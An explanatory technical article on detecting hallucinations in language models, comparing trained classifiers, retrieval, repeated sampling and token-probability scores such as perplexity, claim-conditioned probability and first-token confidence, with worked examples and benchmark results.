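# Four ways to detect hallucinations in language models: trained classifiers, retrieval, repeated sampling and token probabilities

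## What a hallucination detector decides, and the four kinds of evidence it can use

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from those likely to follow the text so far. The result is nearly always fluent, whether or not it is correct. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. A hallucination detector takes all or part of a model's answer and scores how likely it is to be a hallucination. Developers use the score to decide whether to withhold the answer, send it to a person for checking, or search for better information.

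In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the day and month of Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Take the first of these, 3 July, and suppose that nobody at hand knows the truth. There are four places to look for evidence:

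- A classifier, trained on many answers labelled true or false, can examine the answer and give a verdict.
- A search may turn up documents that record the birthday.
- The same question, put to the model again, will show whether the same date comes back.
- The model assigned a probability to "03-07" as it wrote, and that number ought to be low if the model had nothing to go on and 365 dates to pick from.

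Repeating the question is enough to reveal an error here, because three different dates cannot all be right. It works less well on another prompt from the same paper, which asks how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned only "2" or "3". These wrong answers vary much less than the three birthdays, so they look much more like knowledge.

### False, unfaithful, or both

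A factuality error is a false statement about the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied document does not support, whether or not it is true. In an example from *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), the document gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 ft) and the model answers 1,083 metres. That answer is both unfaithful and false. The two errors often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them.

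*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, illustrates the difference between truth and faithfulness with an invented example. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is a faithfulness error because it contradicts the document. "Mars" would have been faithful but false. Without the document, the Paris answer would not be an error at all. Whether a sentence is a hallucination therefore depends on whether it has to match the world or the document. A checker that searches the web will correctly pass the Paris answer, and a checker that compares it with the document will correctly flag it.

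Some researchers, including Bang and colleagues, reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treat factuality as a separate problem. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics is wrong but not hallucinating. They separate the two problems because truth about the world can be disputed and because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to abstain, for example, makes it invent less without adding to its knowledge. However, someone who runs a detector can seldom inspect the training data, and the Tokyo answer misleads readers whether or not it matches that data. The wider sense, which counts false statements whatever their source, is therefore more useful for detection.

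The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination need even more care, because papers define "extrinsic" differently. Brunello uses it for output that cannot be verified from the source text. Bang and colleagues mean output inconsistent with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues include output that contradicts external reality. Results on "extrinsic hallucination" from two papers may therefore measure different things.

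### How much text gets one score

A detector can score a whole answer, a sentence, a claim (a single checkable statement), an entity such as a name or a date, or a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. Most research scores whole answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, does so because finer units are hard to define in the same way for question answering, program code and calls to software tools. The choice makes no difference when the answer is a single fact, such as a birthday. But if one claim in a biography of twenty is false, a single score can show only that something is wrong, not which claim.

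Detectors therefore often split long answers before scoring them. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure, which is to break the answer into parts, extract the facts from each part, and score each fact. The fact scores can then be combined into a score for the whole answer, but a whole-answer score alone can't show where an error is. Splitting takes extra computation and can introduce mistakes, since a poor extraction can turn a true sentence into a false claim.

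The rule for combining claims also changes what counts as an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tests 46 detection scores on several datasets. Two of these, RAGTruth and LongWiki, consist of long answers but have very different rules. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked passages that conflict with the supplied document or lack support in it, and one marked passage makes the whole answer an error. In LongWiki, a model splits each answer into claims and a judge model checks them against Wikipedia. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the share of its claims that are supported and the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32. A score below 0.5 counts as an error. Under this rule, an answer with 40 claims, 8 of them unsupported, scores 0.89 and passes, while an answer with ten claims, all supported,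 scores 0.48 and fails because it is short. Good results on one of these datasets therefore don't show that a detector would work well on the other.

### Tokens, probabilities and hidden states

A token is a word or part of a word, and a common rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. To produce the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. A final component turns the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The token probability is the probability of the token that actually appears in the text, given all the text before it.

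The software that runs the model usually draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the software draws the first candidate more often. At temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so it draws the other two more often. A detector that compares repeated answers depends on this setting, because at a low enough temperature the model will repeat even a guessed answer.

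An entailment model is a separate model that takes two texts and classifies the first as supporting, contradicting or being neutral towards the second. This task is also called natural language inference (NLI). In one of Brunello's examples, the source sentence lists green, yellow and red as the colours of apples. An entailment model should return "contradicts" for "apples could only be blue" and "neutral" for "all apples are delicious". Detectors use such models to compare claims with documents and sampled answers with one another.

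Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated system gives each of a hundred answers an 80% probability of being right, about eighty of them should be. Calibration is separate from ranking answers correctly, because halving every score changes the calibration but not the order.

### How much of the model the detector can see

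Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A black-box detector works from text alone. A grey-box detector also has the token probabilities. A white-box detector has the full internals, including hidden states and attention maps (the weights with which the model draws on earlier tokens), and in practice this requires a copy of the model itself. The four kinds of evidence make different demands:

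| Evidence | Question about the answer | Least access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trained classifier's judgement | Does the classifier reject it? | Text, if the classifier reads the answer; full internals, if it reads hidden states |
| Retrieved documents | Do documents support or contradict it? | Text, and a collection to search |
| Repeated samples | Does the model give the same answer again? | Text, and the means to query the model again |
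| Token probabilities | Did the model give its own words high probability? | Text with probabilities |

The boundaries between these levels are not entirely strict. Where a commercial service withholds the full probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to estimate them by generating several answers and counting. Anyone who has the model can also compute the probabilities after an answer has been written. RAGTruth stores its answers without probabilities, so Agnimo and colleagues fed each answer back through the model that had written it to get the probability of every token. Unlike Li and colleagues, they class any method that needs token probabilities as white-box and have no grey level.

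### AUROC, the usual measure of a detector

Most papers on detection report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ordering yields 1.0.

Suppose a detector scores two hallucinated answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each hallucinated answer pairs with each correct one, which makes six pairs. The answer at 0.9 beats all three correct answers. The answer at 0.4 beats those at 0.3 and 0.1 but loses to the one at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. (A tie counts as half.)

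AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. AUROC also doesn't set the threshold for raising an alarm. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would catch one hallucination, miss the other and flag one correct answer. The number of missed hallucinations and false alarms at a given threshold depends on how common hallucinations are.

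Li and colleagues used AUROC to test whether detectors with more access to a model detect hallucinations better. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, the average was 0.66 for all three groups: text-only detectors, those with probabilities and those with full internals. Scores varied far more within the last group, from 0.57 for CCS to 0.75 for MIND. On Qwen3-8B, text-only detectors averaged 0.61, while the other two groups each averaged 0.65. Most of the best scores in the benchmark come from white-box detectors, which have access to the model's internals, so hidden states seem to contain useful information that many methods fail to extract. All these figures call for caution because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which answers counted as hallucinations.

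### Why surveys count the families differently

Researchers have not agreed on a list of detector families. Li and colleagues sort detectors by access. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) uses three groups: methods that prompt a model to judge, methods that measure uncertainty, and methods that call external tools. Alansari and Luqman use five groups, and their comparison table puts many methods in more than one.

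The most common disagreement is over whether sampling and token probability belong in the same category. Brunello and *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) treat both as forms of "uncertainty". Yang and colleagues classify the lowest token probability in an answer as "internal state" and agreement across samples as "uncertainty". *MultiHaluDet* (2026) lists probability and consistency as two of its four types.

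There is a good argument for treating repeated sampling and token probabilities as one kind of evidence, because samples are drawn from the same probabilities that the other method uses directly. Alansari and Luqman also point out that both methods struggle when a model is confident and wrong, so combining them may add little.

Token probabilities apply to one particular wording of an answer. Yang and colleagues note that "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" are the same answer. Even a model that assigns nearly all its probability to Kigali divides it between the two sentences, so each may look uncertain on its own. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning avoids this problem, but Li and colleagues found that repeated generation consistently takes more computation than reading the probabilities of one answer. The word "uncertainty" also implies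 a link with hallucination, which Agnimo and colleagues found to vary widely and often to be weak. These differences affect the choice of detector, which is reason enough to keep the families separate.

Any classification leaves some methods in more than one category. Semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, can use token probabilities as well as samples. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) lists it among the probability-based methods but notes that it resembles a consistency check and has the same pitfalls. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with further samples from the same model. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) classifies it as a sampling method, while *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) classifies it as a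 form of self-verification.

A workable rule is to classify each method by the source of its decisive evidence. Semantic entropy needs several answers to compare, so it is a sampling method whether or not it also uses token probabilities. EigenScore is also a sampling method because it compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, even though it needs full access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues also include a small classifier that learns to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. It needs samples only during training, so it counts as a trained classifier.

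*HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark of detection methods, treats entailment models as a separate category. Under this rule they are a component, and a method's family depends on what the entailment model compares the answer with. If it compares a claim with documents found by a search, the method counts as retrieval, and if it compares the claim with other samples, the method counts as sampling. When the user has already supplied the document, no search is needed and the result depends on how well the model judges the claim, so the method counts as a trained classifier.

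## Scoring an answer by its token probabilities

This kind of detector uses only simple arithmetic to turn the probabilities of an answer's tokens into a score. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that such scores add neither delay nor cost, though many commercial services don't supply the probabilities. The procedure is to obtain the tokens' log-probabilities, choose which tokens to count, and combine their log-probabilities into one number.

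### Obtaining log-probabilities and choosing tokens

Anyone who runs an open model can read the probabilities directly. With a commercial model, developers have to request them through the company's API, the interface that lets programs query the model. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes two settings. One returns the log-probability of each token in the answer. The other, which only some scores need, adds a few of the most likely alternatives at each position, up to five at that time.

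The simplest method is to count every token, but many tokens carry no factual information. A detector can skip punctuation, openings such as "Answer:", or function words such as "of" and "the". *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses the model's attention weights to select important tokens, which requires access to the model's internals.

To score a single claim in a long answer, the detector uses only the probabilities of the tokens that express it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, had GPT-4 split biographies into claims and then matched the words of each claim to the original text. For one model, Vicuna 13B, about 5% of the claims had no match, so a detector built this way can't score them. In some of these cases, GPT-4 had used words that were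 not in the biography.

### Combining the probabilities

Suppose one answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.95, and another has eight tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. In the table, L is the number of tokens, p₁ to p_L are their probabilities, and logarithms are natural.

| Score | Formula | Four tokens | Eight tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L | 0.137 | 0.168 |
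| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L | −1.99 | −1.79 |
| Length-normalised log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Perplexity | exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L) | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| Minimum token probability | smallest of p₁ … p_L | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two answers have nearly the same sequence probability, although only the first contains a very unlikely token. Every additional token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so eight fairly likely tokens are together about as improbable as four tokens that include one very unlikely one. Dividing by the length removes this effect. A perplexity of 1.25 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.25 equally likely tokens.

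Length-normalised log-probability, perplexity and the geometric mean of the token probabilities always rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. The geometric mean is 1 divided by the perplexity (0.61 and 0.80 here). Some papers use "length-normalised entropy" for the length-normalised log-probability with its sign reversed. A comparison that includes several of these scores therefore tests the same signal more than once.

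Averaging can hide an improbable token in a long answer. If the token at 0.2 appears among 39 others at 0.95, the answer's perplexity is only 1.09. That is better than the eight-token answer's 1.25, even though the improbable token may be the one that states a date or a name. The minimum token probability is still 0.2, but with this measure one unusual but harmless word is enough to flag an answer.

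Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model didn't choose. At position t it is

H_t = −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, or in practice over the alternatives that the service returns. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.2. If a single alternative has the other 0.8, the entropy is 0.50. If four alternatives have 0.2 each, it is 1.61. The token probability is the same in both cases, but in the first the model strongly favoured another token and in the second it had no favourite. Every position has its own entropy, so a detector still has to take the mean or the maximum to get one score.

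### Which combination works best

The best way to combine token probabilities depends on the questions. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the minimum token probability with the geometric mean on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, using Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They set the best threshold for each score and measured F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The minimum did better on the two multiple-choice datasets and the two datasets of open factual questions, and the geometric mean did better on the two arithmetic datasets.

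For single claims, Fadeeva and colleagues found that the maximum entropy worked noticeably better than the average. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of combining token scores into claim scores, and the product gave the best results for every method. The length effect in the example above is probably less harmful here because claims are short.

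In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine an answer's mean and maximum token entropy. They collect token entropies from a set of reference answers, then find the share that are no higher than the new answer's mean and the share no higher than its maximum. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is the square root of the product of these two shares. An answer with a mean at the 60th percentile and a maximum at the 95th would score √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75.

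CES improves only slightly on perplexity. On eight question-answering datasets, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.78 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.60 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. CES raised the average by about 0.005 for both models. Villani and colleagues computed these figures on the same answers from which they took the reference entropies. They also warn that CES loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens. The case for using CES to put scores from different models on one scale is stronger than the case for using it to find more hallucinations.

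### Weighting tokens by relevance

All the scores so far treat every counted token alike. In an example from *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), the question asks for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, and the model answers "density of an object". The word "of" can contribute far more to the score than "density", which carries nearly all the meaning.

Their method, SAR, measures the relevance of a token by deleting it and using a separate model to compare the meaning of the text before and after. The relevance is 1 minus the similarity of the two versions. Dividing each relevance by the total for the answer gives weights w₁ to w_L that add up to 1, and the token-level score is

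TokenSAR = −(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_L log p_L).

Suppose the weights for "density", "of", "an" and "object" are 0.6, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3, and their probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.95. The unlikely token is "an", and the score is 0.17. Swapping the probabilities of "density" and "an" raises the score to 1.00. With equal weights, the score would be 0.50 in both cases.

Duan and colleagues tested TokenSAR on four chat models and two question sets, drawing five answers to each question and averaging their scores. TokenSAR had a mean AUROC of 0.678, against 0.644 for the length-normalised score, which is equivalent to TokenSAR with equal weights. However, the plain sum of negative log-probabilities, with no weights and no correction for length, reached 0.675. Relevance weighting therefore made up for the loss from length normalisation but barely improved on the plain sum. This may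 be because Duan and colleagues judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, which penalises wordy answers, as the plain sum does.

The full SAR method also has a sentence-level part, which raises the probability of an answer when the other samples resemble it. This part alone reached 0.727, and both parts together reached 0.724, so most of SAR's advantage comes from comparing samples.

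### Separating the claim from its wording

Fadeeva and colleagues start from three reasons a token might have a low probability. The probability may be split among different kinds of fact that could come next, such as a graduation year or a field of study. It may be split among several words for the same fact. Or it may be split among facts that can't all be true, and only this last case suggests an error.

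Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to measure only the last case. It takes the ten most likely words at a position, substitutes each one into the text, and asks an entailment model to compare the result with the original. Words that preserve the meaning count as agreement, words that contradict it count as disagreement, and the method drops neutral words. For each word,

CCP = (probability of agreeing words) / (probability of agreeing words + probability of contradicting words).

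Suppose a biography reads "she studied painting", and the probabilities at the last word are 0.3 for "painting", 0.2 for "art", 0.1 for "acting" and 0.4 for "in". CCP leaves out "in" because it would have begun a statement about where she studied. If the entailment model treats "art" as another wording of "painting", the CCP of "painting" is (0.3 + 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.83, compared with a token probability of 0.3. The uncertainty of a whole claim is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words fixed at 1.

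The test used biographies of 100 famous people. An automatic fact-checker, FActScore, compared each claim with Wikipedia to provide the labels. AUROC for the four models that wrote in English was as follows:

| Model | CCP | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Maximum token entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
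| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

CCP was the best score for every model, but none of these figures is high. GPT-3.5-turbo may have done worst partly because OpenAI's API returned only five alternatives per token. On 100 Vicuna claims that people had checked, CCP reached 0.78, against 0.72 for FActScore itself. That is encouraging for a method that uses no outside documents, but the sample is very small.

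Estimates of how much running time CCP adds differ widely. Fadeeva and colleagues measured about 8%, or 3% with a smaller entailment model, excluding the time spent splitting the text into claims. Dentan and colleagues found that versions of CCP accurate enough to compete with their own method added 46% on a GPU and up to 369% without one.

Their alternative, Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC), replaces the entailment model with word statistics. In one of their examples, a model has written "$1," and is likely to continue with either "699" or "499". These two tokens tend to have the same neighbours in Wikipedia, because either can replace the other in a sentence. KTC treats candidates with shared neighbours as contradictory and computes an entropy that merges candidates that don't contradict each other. The result is close to zero when no candidates contradict each other and equals the ordinary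 token entropy when they all do.

Synonyms share neighbours too, so Dentan and colleagues checked whether KTC wrongly scores them as contradictory. KTC scored 100 pairs of synonyms as much less contradictory than other pairs of related words.

They compared the methods on 9,359 hand-labelled claims from 16 models in four languages. CCP had the best AUROC overall. KTC came second and added only 5.6% to the running time. KTC did better among the highest-scoring claims, which matters when a reviewer has to check each flagged claim. At thresholds that caught no more than a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims KTC flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP.

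Even so, most of KTC's performance comes from ordinary token entropy. Dentan and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of flagged claims are false. Token entropy alone scored 0.452, and KTC scored at most 0.476.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another approach is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability that the first token of the model's reply is "True". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The score doesn't depend on how the answer was worded, because it is the probability of a verdict rather than of the answer's text. The method requires running the model a second time.

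In Fadeeva and colleagues' biography test, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.61 on the four English sets, about the same as perplexity and below CCP. It did better on Chinese biographies written by Yi 6B, where it scored 0.63 and CCP scored 0.64. It also had the highest area under the precision-recall curve of the methods tested on GPT-3.5-turbo, so it can be worth testing even where its AUROC is poor.

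P(True) differs from stated confidence, where the model writes how sure it is, for example as a number from 0 to 100. P(True) uses a probability that the model computes but doesn't print. Stated confidence is ordinary output text, so the model can write "90" whatever probability it assigned to the answer. But stated confidence can be obtained from any model, even one that doesn't return probabilities.

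The written scale also limits how finely a detector can rank answers. Bouchard and Chauhan asked models to reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", which they scored as 1, 0 and 0.5. With only three possible scores, many answers tie. On one set of arithmetic problems, the best of these verdicts had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, while the best sampling method reached 0.88. They used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and note that newer models may judge better.

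### First-token confidence

Most of the refinements above add computation to improve the score. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) instead uses only the probabilities at the answer's first token. When a model answers "Who wrote Hamlet?" in as few words as possible, the first token usually determines which name it gives. If several names are plausible, the probability at that position should already be spread across them.

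They take the first token of the answer, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They keep the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy H. First-token confidence is

φ_first = 1 − H / log 100.

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. Ten equally likely tokens give 0.5 and two give 0.85, so a model evenly divided between two wrong answers still appears fairly confident.

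Gabriel and Wang tested the score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model answered the same 2,000 factual questions, 1,000 each from the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets, without access to documents. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the accepted answers.

The main rival was agreement among ten further answers, sampled at temperature 0.7. An entailment model grouped the answers by meaning, and the score was the share of samples that meant the same as the original. The researchers also asked each model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The AUROC figures were:

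| Questions | Model | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Agreement in meaning | First-token confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA | Llama | 27% | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA | Mistral | 25% | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA | Qwen | 19% | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 64% | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 62% | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 52% | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
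| Mean | | 42% | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

First-token confidence requires generating only one answer, while the sampling method requires eleven and the entailment model. It scored higher than agreement in meaning in all six rows, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches the sampling method. Comparing the wording of the ten samples gave a mean of 0.791, so grouping them by meaning added almost nothing on answers this short.

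Gabriel and Wang also tested whether the two signals overlap, and found a correlation between first-token confidence and agreement in meaning of 0.54 to 0.76, with a mean of 0.67. Combining the two scores with logistic regression, a standard method for weighting several inputs, raised AUROC by 0.021 on average over first-token confidence alone, and by 0.045 for Mistral on TriviaQA. They conclude that the first token already captures most of what sampling reveals. The average gain is small, but it is nearly as large as the 0.027 lead that first-token confidence has over agreement, so the samples contain some additional information.

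Wrong answers tend to be longer, so the researchers also checked whether the score merely tracked length. On PopQA, the correlation between the score and length almost disappeared once they controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral, so length explains a little of the result there.

Gabriel and Wang list several limits. They tested only short answers in English, three fairly small models and two datasets, and always kept 100 tokens. The judge belongs to the same family as one of the models it graded. They do not expect the score to catch false answers that the model gives with high probability. They also did not compare it with sequence probability or P(True), so the experiment doesn't show whether the first token is better than the rest of the answer or just takes less compute than sampling.

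The method also depends on the prompt, which told the models to answer in as few words as possible and give no explanations. If a model began its answer with "The capital of Australia is", the rule for skipping tokens would select "The", whose probability doesn't show how confident the model is about the capital. For longer answers, a developer would have to find the token where the fact begins.

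### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

As of September 2026, OpenAI lets users request log-probabilities with an answer. In a thread on its developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that requesting 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4.1 nano works. Twenty alternatives are enough for CCP, which uses ten, but not for first-token confidence as Gabriel and Wang defined it. Villani and colleagues also obtained log-probabilities from three versions of GPT-4.1 and from GPT-4o-mini.

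Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, are more restricted. In August 2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, said its reasoning models did not support log-probabilities or the temperature setting, so developers also couldn't control how much repeated answers varied. OpenAI returns the reasoning tokens only in encrypted form.

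Developers can turn off reasoning in some newer models. OpenAI lists "none" as a reasoning setting for GPT-5.6, as does its guide to its latest models for GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.1 Sol has no such setting, and neither does Astra, the company's most capable model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If the restriction on log-probabilities applies to reasoning and not to particular models, GPT-5.6 and Terra may return them with reasoning off, while Sol and Astra would not. The safest course is to send a test request to the exact model and setting, and to repeat it whenever either changes.

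Support for token probabilities at other companies also has to be checked for each model. Bouchard and Chauhan obtained them from Gemini 1.0 Pro but not from the version of GPT-3.5 they used, and both models are now old.

In any case, log-probabilities for the final answer would be less informative in a reasoning model, because they also depend on the hidden reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the year must be 1912", the model will probably assign "1912" a probability close to 1 when it repeats the year in the answer. Any doubt about the year would have shown up in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which the developer can't see.

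## Testing the assumption that low probability means hallucination

A detector that flags improbable answers assumes that a model gives less probability to false statements than to true ones. Models acquire their probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The assumption therefore depends on three premises:

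- After pretraining, the probability of a claim matches how often such claims are true.
- The probability of the words matches the probability of the claim they express.
- Post-training preserves both matches.

Where one of these fails, the detector either raises a false alarm about a correct answer or misses a wrong one.

### Do the probabilities track the truth?

Base models should be somewhat calibrated because pretraining minimises the average negative log-probability of the training text. Suppose that texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability make up 60% of the training data but 70% of what the model generates. Scaling those probabilities down a little would fit the training data better, so training can still reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the gap between the two shares, which they call δ (0.10 here), equals the slope of the training loss under this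 rescaling, so δ should be close to zero once training has converged.

This is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns only one threshold, and a model that gave every possible text the same probability would satisfy it without having learned anything.

The same paper connects calibration to detection. Take a classifier that accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong responses to the question, and let |V| be the number of acceptable ones. Rearranged, the paper's main result for base models is

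classifier's error rate ≤ (model's error rate + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a calibrated model gets 20% of such questions wrong, the classifier is wrong at most about 10% of the time. This bound doesn't guarantee that a probability-based detector will do as well in use, because half of the classifier's test cases are correct training examples and the other half are wrong answers picked uniformly at random. In use, the only wrong answers a detector checks are those the model produced, which tend to be the ones it gave more probability.

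The assumption is best supported for rare, arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. When the model guesses a date, that date should have a low probability. But a correct date that appeared only once in training may also have a low probability, so the method will produce some false alarms.

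However, this kind of calibration means that the model's probabilities match its training text, which may be wrong about the world. If most pages that quote a saying credit it to the wrong person, a well-trained model will give the wrong name a high probability. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* mentions outdated knowledge as another cause of errors at low uncertainty. For example, a model trained before an election may name the previous office-holder with near-certainty. In defence of the assumption, Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But where such an error remains, no calculation from the probabilities will reveal it, because the probabilities correctly reflect the training text.

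A model can also be badly suited to a task. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is hard because the model receives the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than letters. DeepSeek-V3 kept giving the same two wrong answers, which suggests at least one had a fairly high probability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and counts correctly.

### Do the words track the claim?

Suppose a model can phrase the correct answer to a question in three ways, each with a probability of 0.3, and gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.1. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.9, but each phrasing has only 0.3. A detector that flags any answer with a probability below 0.5 will raise a false alarm whichever correct phrasing the model uses. If a wrong answer to another question has only one phrasing, with a probability of 0.4, the detector will also rank that wrong answer above this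 correct one.

Splitting probability among several correct wordings can even cause an error. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of 0.501 to tokens that could begin an accepted name, mostly divided among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The most likely single token was "Mos" (0.312), the start of a competing answer, so software that always takes the most likely token will choose it.

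Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings largely restores the link between probability and truth. In seven post-trained models, the total probability on tokens that could begin the correct answer differed from the actual rate of correct answers by an average of only 0.02 to 0.10. A detector can't use this total, because computing it requires the correct answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are also calibrated over meanings when they answer without writing out their reasoning, and that even models with a billion parameters or fewer do well. A detector can approximate the total probability of each meaning by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning.

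The effect of competing wordings depends on the length of the answer. Yeom and colleagues measure the effective number of tokens that share the correct answer's probability, which is the square of the tokens' total probability divided by the sum of their squared probabilities. Three tokens at 0.3 each give 0.81/0.27, or 3. Among 840 correct short answers from Qwen3.5-9B Instruct, the average was only 1.16, so there was little competition at the first token. This may be why first-token confidence works as well as it does on short answers.

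Scores that cover the whole answer do worse. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, length-normalised entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.69 across three models and four question sets. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC in all twelve tests. The gap was widest on biomedical questions answered by Llama-2-7B-chat, where length-normalised entropy scored 0.47 and semantic entropy scored 0.84. Answers counted as correct if they shared enough words with a reference answer, so differences in answer length may account for part of the gap.

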